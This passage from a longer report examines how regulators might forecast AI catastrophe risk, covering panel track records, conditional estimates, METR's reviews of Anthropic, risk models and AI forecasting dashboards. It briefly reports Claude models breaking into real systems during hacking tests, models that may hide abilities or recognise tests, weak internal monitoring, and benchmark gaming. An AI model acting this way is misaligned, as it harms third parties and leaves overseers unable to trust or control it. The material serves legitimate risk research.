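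People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench error arose partly because some respondents argued from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. For a regulator, this error is more worrying than the ones in mathematics. The AI Futures Project recalls in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that forecasters in what was probably the same survey underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

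### Underestimating progress and underestimating danger

A panel that keeps underestimating AI progress may also be underestimating the risk of catastrophe, and we can use its conditional forecasts to estimate by how much. LEAP's experts put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If they gave rapid progress 30 percentage points too little probability and slow progress 30 too much, correcting this would add 0.3 × (5% − 1%), or 1.2 percentage points, to their overall 2%. That increase is substantial but much smaller than the gap between their forecast and that of someone like Hubinger.

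The 2022 superforecasters can be checked in the same way. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070. A superforecaster who had been completely wrong about timing could therefore move to 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%, without contradicting any earlier forecast. The two groups disagreed mostly about what advanced AI would do, and a maths score is little evidence about that.

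Faster progress could even make some people less worried, as explosive economic growth would have done for eight participants in the adversarial collaboration.

On the other hand, many sceptics gave low risks because they thought the world changes slowly. If that assumption has failed repeatedly for AI's abilities, they should trust it a bit less for AI's effects. In the sceptics' favour, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record so far fits a world in which AI's abilities grow quickly and society changes slowly, and it isn't clear whether that world is safer. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, but someone who wants to build a weapon doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt AI first.

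### Seeding a catastrophe panel with short-run questions

A commissioner can build up a more relevant record than the tournament's by adding short-run questions to every wave of the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for superforecasters, machine-learning researchers and prediction markets. A catastrophe panel also needs questions about harm and about whether safeguards work, for example:

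| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Incidents | What losses from cyber-enabled crime will the FBI report for 2027? |
| Incidents | Will a developer disclose by the end of 2027 that one of its models broke into another organisation's computers? |
| Capabilities | What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR has published by the end of 2027? |
| Safeguards | Will METR's next review of an Anthropic risk report reject the company's main conclusion? |
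| Safeguards | Will outside researchers publish a way round a named model's biological-weapon safeguards within 30 days of its release? |

The organisers could proceed as follows:

1. Write about 60 questions over the first two years, spread evenly across the three subjects. Imagine one forecaster who gives 20% to every event and another who gives 10%, when 20% is correct. It takes about 52 unrelated questions before the evidence can be expected to favour the better forecaster by ten to one. Rarer events would take far more, so most questions should have a realistic chance of going either way.
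2. Choose some questions where a reassuring surprise is as likely as an alarming one. Otherwise a panellist who expects the worst of everything will look brilliant in a bad year.
3. Ask separately about the event and its official recognition. For the Millennium problems, that would have meant one question about a computer-checked proof and another about the Clay Institute's decision.
4. Record what a no-change rule and a trend rule would predict on the day the survey opens. The trend rule needs some care, because Todd admits to having overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. An AI forecaster would be a harder standard to beat, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions.
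5. Have panellists say in advance what their catastrophe estimate would be after each possible answer, then repeat the catastrophe question once the answer is in. Someone who said that a break-in would raise their estimate from 2% to 4%, and who still says 2% after one, should explain why.
6. Publish accuracy by group and by subject, and test again each year whether the more accurate panellists give higher or lower risks. If a clear relationship appears on the questions about incidents and safeguards, the regulator will have a reason to favour one group's estimate that it doesn't have today.

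### Signs of a failing panel

Some error is normal, so the organisers should decide beforehand how much would worry them. If the panel's medians are unbiased and the questions are unrelated, there is only about a 2% chance that nine or more outcomes out of ten will fall on the same side of the median. If panellists give well-calibrated 5th and 95th percentiles, about two outcomes in 20 should fall outside that range, and there is about a 4% chance that five or more will. Related questions make these results more likely, so one bad wave doesn't prove that the panel has a problem. If two bad waves in a row have errors in the same direction, the organisers should look for a shared mistake.

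It is also a bad sign if a panel repeatedly does worse than the trend rule on AI questions, because anyone can apply that rule with little effort. Another bad sign is if a milestone arrives years early and the panel doesn't change its later dates. LEAP's superforecasters are doing reasonably well on the second test, since they have raised their expectations as AI progress outpaced their forecasts.

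Mistakes in reporting matter less than how the organisers respond to them. LEAP's organisers corrected their vote-share error in both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. A panel whose organisers defended an error like this would deserve much less trust.

The organisers should also check when developers could have known the answers. If the panel does well on events that surprised everyone and badly on the abilities of models that developers had already built but not released, the panellists lack information, and replacing them won't help much.

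## Making an estimate without access to the models

Panellists without access to unreleased models can still test released ones, compare benchmark scores, and read the safety reports and incident disclosures that developers publish. But they don't hear about incidents or test results that a developer keeps to itself. The table divides an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe into five parts and lists the evidence for each.

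| Part of the estimate | Evidence outsiders have | Evidence only the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| What can the best models do? | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models |
| Would a model do harm on its own initiative? | Published alignment tests, disclosed incidents | Full records of how models behave inside the company |
| Would the developer's safeguards stop it? | Attempts to get round the safeguards on released models | What internal monitoring catches and misses |
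| How fast is AI improving? | Dates and scores of released models | Scores of internal models, staff surveys, training plans |
| Could the rest of society prevent or contain the harm? | Nearly everything, such as records of past epidemics and cyberattacks | Very little |

Outsiders are at almost no disadvantage on the last part. An epidemiologist doesn't need a model's test results to judge how far a pathogen would spread. The disadvantage can be large on the first four parts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model, identified only as "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. If a developer keeps its best model internal for six months, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public model's time horizon will be only about a third as long as the best internal model's.

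Lack of access to the models matters more for forecasts about 2030 than for forecasts about 2100. Most of today's secret test results will be public or obsolete within a couple of years, and no developer can test the models it will build in the 2060s. Evidence about the pace of progress is a partial exception, since it affects forecasts for every later date.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases in July 2026. In August, while collecting material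 for METR, it came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained the fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A panellist asked about such incidents in the spring could not have known about the January case, and Anthropic apparently didn't know about it until August.

Published evidence can also be hard to use. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that outside scientists struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards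 because they know so much less than the companies' staff.

### Separating the capability from the harm

A panel can avoid much of this problem by not estimating what the models can do. The panellists estimate the risk on the assumption that a model has a certain capability, and again on the assumption that no model has it. Someone with access then finds out which assumption is true. If c is the probability that the capability exists, the overall risk is:

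c × (risk with the capability) + (1 − c) × (risk without it)

The panellists can supply the two risks without seeing any confidential test results, and the evaluator can supply c without knowing anything about epidemics.

The best example so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biosecurity study of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Its 46 experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and similar places. Of these, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. They and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk for 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what language models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

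| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. The Virology Capabilities Test, in the second row, measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. If the yearly risk stayed at 1.5% for five years, the chance of at least one such epidemic over that period would be about 7%, compared with 1.5% at the original rate.

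The second and third figures are a little strange, because an AI that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus sounds much more dangerous than one that does well on a test, yet the median expert gave it a slightly lower risk. With only 46 experts, the difference may be due to chance. But several other capabilities also raised the risk by about the same amount, so the experts may have treated each scenario as a general sign that AI had become good at biology. If so, the study is better evidence for the size of the increase they expected, roughly fivefold, than for which capability would cause it.

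The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They are protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal requirement for companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. In the scenario, developers also keep the weights of frontier models private so that people can't download a model and remove its restrictions. This may be the hardest condition to meet. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found closed models only slightly ahead of open ones, and warns that dangerous capabilities could spread before anyone has adequate safeguards in place.

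Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But in April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test, at least five years earlier than most of the experts had forecast. Models had probably also reached another threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

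The panellists made this error in the part of the estimate that a test could settle. The 1.5% may also be wrong, but it can't be tested in a laboratory. OpenAI released o3 to the public that same month, so discovering the error required someone to run the test and recruit virologists for the comparison, but not secret access to the model.

### What a test result does to the estimate

Suppose a panel gives the virology capability a 20% chance of existing, and takes 0.3% as the yearly risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is then:

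0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.54%

If testing confirms the capability, the estimate almost triples, to 1.5%, although no panellist has changed their mind about biology. If testing rules it out, the estimate falls to 0.3%.

The example is simplified, because the 0.3% was the experts' overall forecast for 2028 and so already allowed for some chance that models would become this capable. Anyone who forecasts 0.3% overall and 1.5% if models have the capability can't consistently give the capability more than a 20% chance. At 20%, it would account for the entire 0.3%, leaving no risk of an epidemic without it. A commissioner should therefore ask directly for the risk if no model has the capability.

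Real tests also make mistakes. Imagine one that detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. Starting from a 20% chance, Bayes' rule gives the following:

| Test result | Chance that the capability exists | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 1.26% |
| Negative | 5% | 0.36% |

Anthropic says its own tests might miss something because models could have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. If the test detected only 40% of capable models, a negative result would leave about a 14% chance that the capability existed. The risk would then be 0.46%, not much lower than before the test.

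The panel and the evaluator also have to define the capability in the same way. The experts' 1.5% estimate was conditional on a score on a particular test, which isn't the same as the ability to make a weapon. After o3's result, one expert might have decided that the test was easier than it had seemed and lowered the estimate, while another might have decided that AI was progressing much faster in general and raised it. The organisers should ask the conditional question again as soon as the result is known, because the panellists answered it when the result was hypothetical.

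An AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would cause about 800 million deaths, or 8,000 times as many as the epidemic in the study. To estimate its probability, the panel would need at least one more stage, in which the organisers ask how likely an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is to go on to kill 800 million. Epidemiologists could estimate this without access to the models.

The method works less well for loss of control. Testers know how to approach the question of whether a model can do something dangerous, but whether it would do it if it thought it could succeed depends on how it behaves when nobody is testing it. An evaluator can search records of internal use for warning signs, and a panel can estimate the risk with and without such signs. Finding no signs, however, would be much weaker evidence of low risk than a low score on a virology test.

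### What access changed in METR's reviews

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what someone with access learns that a panellist can't. In its first review, which covered the February risk report, METR could draw on non-public material, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model.

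An outsider who knew of this evidence might have assumed it was strong. METR thought the survey results provided little information about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research, which any panellist could have noticed. So a reviewer with access sometimes learns that the private evidence should carry less weight than outsiders are giving it.

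The October review covered the August report's treatment of the risk of misaligned behaviour. The reviewers had only the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

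A change of opinion about monitoring can greatly change a risk estimate. If a panellist believes that monitoring catches 95% of dangerous actions but it catches only 85%, three times as many get through as the panellist assumed, which triples the risk by that route. The reviewers accepted that the overall risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A panellist who read only that the risk was "low" might have credited the safeguards and expected the risk to stay low as models improve, but the reviewers' reasoning suggests that it might not.

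### The pace of progress

METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly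 two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have guessed a factor of 1.3 from it.

METR itself estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

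A range that wide greatly changes a forecast. A capability that panellists expect in four years at the old pace would arrive in about 3.6 years at 1.1 times that pace, two years at twice the pace, and 1.4 years at 2.9 times. If the pace were faster, they would also have to give more weight to rapid progress. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

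It is less clear how much of this required access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace. Data from internal models make that argument hard to sustain, but they raise the estimated speed-up only to 1.9, from about 1.7 based on a document Anthropic had already published. However, Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The private data seem to have mattered less for the central estimate than for ruling out an explanation that well-informed people found plausible.

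For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked from records and interviews. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic's measurements of them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

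A panellist therefore receives METR's interpretation without the means to form their own, and would repeat any mistake in it. Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, but expected redactions to make this only partly possible.

### Getting more out of an evaluator

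Commissioners could make better use of an evaluator's access by giving the evaluator questions from the panel. Before the review starts, the panel would list perhaps ten facts that would change its estimates most, with exact thresholds. It might ask whether any internal model has matched the best virologists, or whether monitoring catches at least 90% of the dangerous actions that testers plant. The evaluator would answer yes, no or uncertain. These answers would be of little use to a competitor, so the developer would have less reason to redact them.

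The developer should agree beforehand that, for each question, the evaluator will publish either the answer or a statement that the developer blocked it. Otherwise the public might see only the reassuring answers. METR's agreement with Anthropic partly did this by allowing METR to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on them.

Another option is to let some of the panellists see the private evidence. If 30 members are willing to sign a confidentiality agreement, the organisers could choose 15 at random to read the evidence, then publish both groups' medians. The difference would measure how much the lack of access affects the panel's estimate. The choice should be random because the members who are keenest to see the evidence may already be more worried. Groups this small can only reliably detect a large difference, but a tenfold one should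 be visible. The 15 couldn't explain their reasons to the others, and the organisers would have to watch for hints in the discussion.

### Building an estimate from expert judgements

Splitting an estimate into a capability and a harm is a simple case of risk modelling. In more elaborate models, the route to a disaster is divided into many steps, and experts estimate each one. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, has developed such models. In a 2025 pilot, its researchers had experts use results on Cybench, the test of hacking skills, to estimate probabilities of harm. Several SaferAI staff also helped write the September 2026 workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, which compares scenario-based models with a rival approach that uses Bayesian networks.

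A scenario-based model of a cyberattack might assume, with invented figures, that:

- 50 criminal groups a year use AI to attempt a highly destructive attack
- 10% of them break into a suitable target
- 10% of those take control of its equipment
- 1% of those do more than $1 billion of damage

The expected number of such attacks is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year, or roughly a 0.5% chance. If tests show that a new model would double the share of groups that break in, the risk doubles to 1%. A regulator can see where the test result entered this calculation, but not how it affected a panellist's overall estimate.

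The steps are not usually independent, however. Suppose one group in ten is highly skilled and has a 70% chance of success at each of the first two steps, while the others have a chance of about 3.3% at each. About 5% of groups would pass both steps, nearly all of them skilled, but multiplying the average chance of 10% per step gives only 1%. A Bayesian network can avoid this mistake because it records how the probability of each step depends on earlier steps and on factors such as skill. Analysts can also use it to update the estimate when a new test result or incident comes in.

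This approach requires experts to answer many questions. If a step depends on five yes-or-no factors, they have to give a probability for each of the 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. Ten such steps require 320 probabilities, which would take 16 hours at three minutes each. By comparison, LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its early surveys. Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as virology to answer well, and Jackson and colleagues say that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get even from those who do.

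Errors in the inputs also multiply. Suppose each of the four numbers in the cyberattack example could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, their logarithms add up like random steps, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√4, or nine. The 0.5% estimate could reasonably be anything from about 0.06% to 4.5%. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. A detailed model can thus be less precise than it looks, and no more precise than asking a panel for the total, but it is still useful for identifying which of the four numbers most needs better evidence.

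Wisakanto and colleagues respond to this by having assessors choose a band for each probability, about a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions and evidence. This represents the uncertainty more honestly than a figure such as 0.54%, but it is less convenient for a regulator with a fixed limit. If the limit were 1% and the estimate were "between 0.3% and 3%", the regulator couldn't tell whether the risk exceeded the limit.

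### Pathways that nobody listed

All these models leave out disasters that nobody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike a power station, may discover new ways to fail. In their method, assessors work forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harms society could suffer, which should catch some pathways that either search alone would miss. They also recommend a generous margin for risks that remain unknown.

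The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues propose a more imaginative way to search for possible catastrophes in a 2025 paper on what they call "dark speculation". One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The researchers want to keep the two jobs independent because a writer who also had to supply the probabilities might drop a scenario for seeming far-fetched before anyone else had considered it. But the method still depends on someone thinking of the scenario, and a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is.

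Biologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A commissioner could do something similar with two teams that list pathways separately. If the first team lists 20 and the second lists 15, with 10 on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's pathways. It has probably found about half of all the pathways, which would make 30 in total. The teams have listed 25 different pathways, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because a pathway that is hard for one team to imagine will usually be hard for the other too.

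The missing pathways might also be unusually dangerous, since nobody has prepared for them. After showing panellists the list, the organisers should ask what share of the total risk comes from pathways that aren't on it. If the listed pathways add up to 0.5% and the median panellist thinks a third of the total risk comes from unlisted ones, the estimated total is 0.75%. Without that question, the commissioner would be assuming that the list is complete.

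## Using AI models as the forecasters

An AI model can easily produce the 320 probabilities that would take a human expert 16 hours, and can do so again every week. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with only one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

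In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each of four models chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The institute repeats this weekly and publishes the models' unweighted median. The table compares the first results for AI catastrophe with the May and June medians of LEAP's experts. Its last column converts the models' figures into a yearly risk for the period since the previous date.

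| AI catastrophe by | AI models | LEAP's experts | Models' yearly risk since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | – | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 2% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 0.14% |

The experts' figures imply a nearly constant yearly risk, while the models' figures imply one that rises steeply and later falls. The models' pattern is easier to reconcile with a technology that is still improving.

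For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the forecasts are therefore roughly similar, while Opus 5's is slightly below that of the human experts.

The models' forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was also higher, at 8.5% compared with the experts' 4.2%. Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. Medians don't subtract exactly, but nearly all of the difference seems to come from the forecasts about AI.

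The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months. Each model gave a forecast assuming that the best score on the Epoch index would reach a level the model had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the forecast for AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's experts more than tripled their forecast in a rapid-progress scenario, but that scenario was a much bigger change than six months of strong progress.

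### Accuracy on short-run questions

The main reason to take these numbers seriously is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. Nine months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

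"Statistically indistinguishable" means the institute couldn't reject the hypothesis of equal accuracy. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A test can fail to detect a real difference because it has too little data, so this result doesn't show that the systems are equally accurate.

The AIRO ensemble is a different system from those three. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into parts, gathers and filters recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Harford reports that the best specialised systems score 68.8 on the institute's accuracy index, almost level with superforecasters, while models without special tuning score just over 61. AIRO's models should score higher than these untuned models because they do their own research. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind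 the specialised systems.

AI systems have also done well on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in August they held five of the top ten places in the platform's summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of these systems, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Metaculus also runs a stricter contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score relative to the professionals as −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −0.26 in summer 2026. This means the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did in the earlier contest and about 0.3% less in the later one. The latest difference is far from statistically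 significant, though professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a larger AI panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, has disputed the ForecastBench comparison all year. In February, before the parity announcement, it complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many questions were about data-rich subjects such as weather, sport and finance. It also quoted a LEAP respondent who pointed out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will pass by luck.

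After the announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last answered in July 2024, working mostly alone and updating little, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

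A more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the market prices they are given. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts. Dominus (2026), a forum writer who reanalysed the benchmark in August, found that none of 527 forecasters reliably beat the market price they were given. But the superforecasters' median didn't beat it either, so this criticism applies as much to the human standard as to the AI systems.

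Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but didn't beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% probability, while the AI was below 90% for a time. Good Judgment treats this as a sign of the superforecasters' better judgement, but on a single decision, 100% against 90% favours them by a ratio of only 1.1 to one.

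Together, the objections make it doubtful that the AI systems have fully caught up with a well-run team of superforecasters, but they don't suggest a large gap on short-run questions. The copying problem is the most worrying for AI catastrophe, because the systems would be copying other people's guesses rather than a well-informed market price.

### Rare, distant and conditional questions

Skill at forecasting next month's share prices may not carry over to forecasting a catastrophe in 2050. For human panels, the problem is mostly that evidence is missing, but there is evidence that AI models fail in a specific way.

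Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the start of a number series and asked them to forecast several percentiles for later values. In simulated epidemics, infections grew exponentially until public-health measures brought them down. Models with higher scores on the Epoch index made worse forecasts of these epidemics (rank correlation −0.62). When growth was linear before a similar drop, the higher-scoring models made better forecasts (+0.61).

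The same thing happened with real data on covid, house prices, hyperinflation and 1,339 seasons of measles in American states before the vaccine. On measles, the more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse at 20 weeks. They raised their 90th percentiles to follow the growth but barely moved their 10th percentiles. When the growth stopped, the high forecasts were badly wrong.

Relevant knowledge didn't reliably stop models from extrapolating a trend too far. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 forecast Brazil's inflation for the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

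This matters for AIRO because the dashboard selects its models by their score on the same index. AI's abilities have also been growing exponentially, and nobody knows whether that growth will continue. If the models extrapolate too readily, their figures for 2050 may be too high. Merrill and colleagues found no reversal on yes-or-no questions, the kind AIRO uses for its catastrophe forecasts, but this is partly because scoring a single threshold hides errors in the upper tail. Whether harm reaches a tenth of humanity depends on that tail.

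The known errors in forecasts of AI progress are in the other direction. Alexander recalls that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. We can't assume that the two biases cancel out and that 6% is therefore about right.

Conditional forecasts are probably even less reliable. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The factor of 1.42 is therefore less trustworthy than the 0.47% it multiplies, as are AIRO's preliminary forecasts of risk under different policies, which a regulator would most like to use.

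Conditional forecasts from AI models, like those from human panels, don't show what a policy would cause. The institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then compare an AI system's forecast of the effect with the actual effect. They can't do this for a real law, because they can't observe the same country both with and without it.

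### Independence from developers and from human panels

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products a regulator wants to assess, made all four launch models. The rule of one model per family allows this because a company can have several families. Limiting the ensemble to one model per developer would be a simple improvement.

A developer could train a model to give reassuring answers about AI, or do so by accident while training it to be less alarming. The first results show no obvious sign of this. The models gave higher risk estimates than human experts, and the lowest and highest forecasts for 2050 came from different companies' models. But outsiders can't check whether a model that forecasts 6% would have forecast 10% before such training. Harford finds the prospect of forecasts from systems controlled by such powerful companies "not wholly reassuring", which seems fair even if nobody has tampered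 with the models.

The models' errors are also likely to be correlated. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction-or-disempowerment question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, without giving them web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo what people have written, including the published polls.

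If the models' errors are correlated, agreement among them is weak evidence. Four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, by the standard formula for panellists with correlated errors. Agreement between AI and human panels is weak evidence for the same reason, especially as AIRO's models can look up LEAP's results during their research. They at least didn't simply copy those results, since their 2050 figure differs from LEAP's by a factor of three.

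AI will also increasingly influence human forecasts. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Panellists can also now read AIRO's forecasts before giving their own. LEAP's experts answered in May and June, before the dashboard existed. Later human panels should record whether members used AI and whether they had seen AIRO's estimate.

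### Advantages and checks

AI panels are far cheaper and faster than human ones. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) notes that a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Kauk made 3,330 model queries in one day. Researchers can also give an AI panel exactly the same wording every week and, because it doesn't tire, ask it about many dates and levels of harm.

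However, a newer model replaces an older one on the panel whenever it scores higher, so the median can change even if no model has changed its forecast. If a model resembling GPT-6 Astra replaced Opus 5, the figure for 2050 would probably rise. The institute publishes each model's forecasts, so a user can check whether the remaining models also changed theirs.

A user should find out how much a model's answers vary between identical runs before relying on a change in them. In Kauk's study, about half of the variation in single answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was noise from one run to the next. Averaging five runs raised the share from lasting differences to 85%.

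The next test is to reword the question, for example by asking for chances in 100,000 instead of a percentage, or for the probability that no catastrophe happens. When Lorenz and Fritz ran AI panels on questions that human experts had already answered, they traced a persistent gap between the AI and human estimates on ransomware to an ambiguity in the question. Clearer instructions brought the estimates into line. If rewording changes the answer, the question itself may be faulty, and human panellists could have misread it too.

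**Swapping models** tests how much the forecasts depend on particular developers. A regulator should include models from other companies and countries, and at least one open-weight model, which it can run on its own computers so that the developer can't change it unnoticed. Lorenz and Fritz found that two open-weight models matched the leading closed ones at predicting how well AI agents would do on hacking tests. Kauk found somewhat higher risk estimates from Chinese models than from American ones, and from expensive models than from cheap ones. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest.

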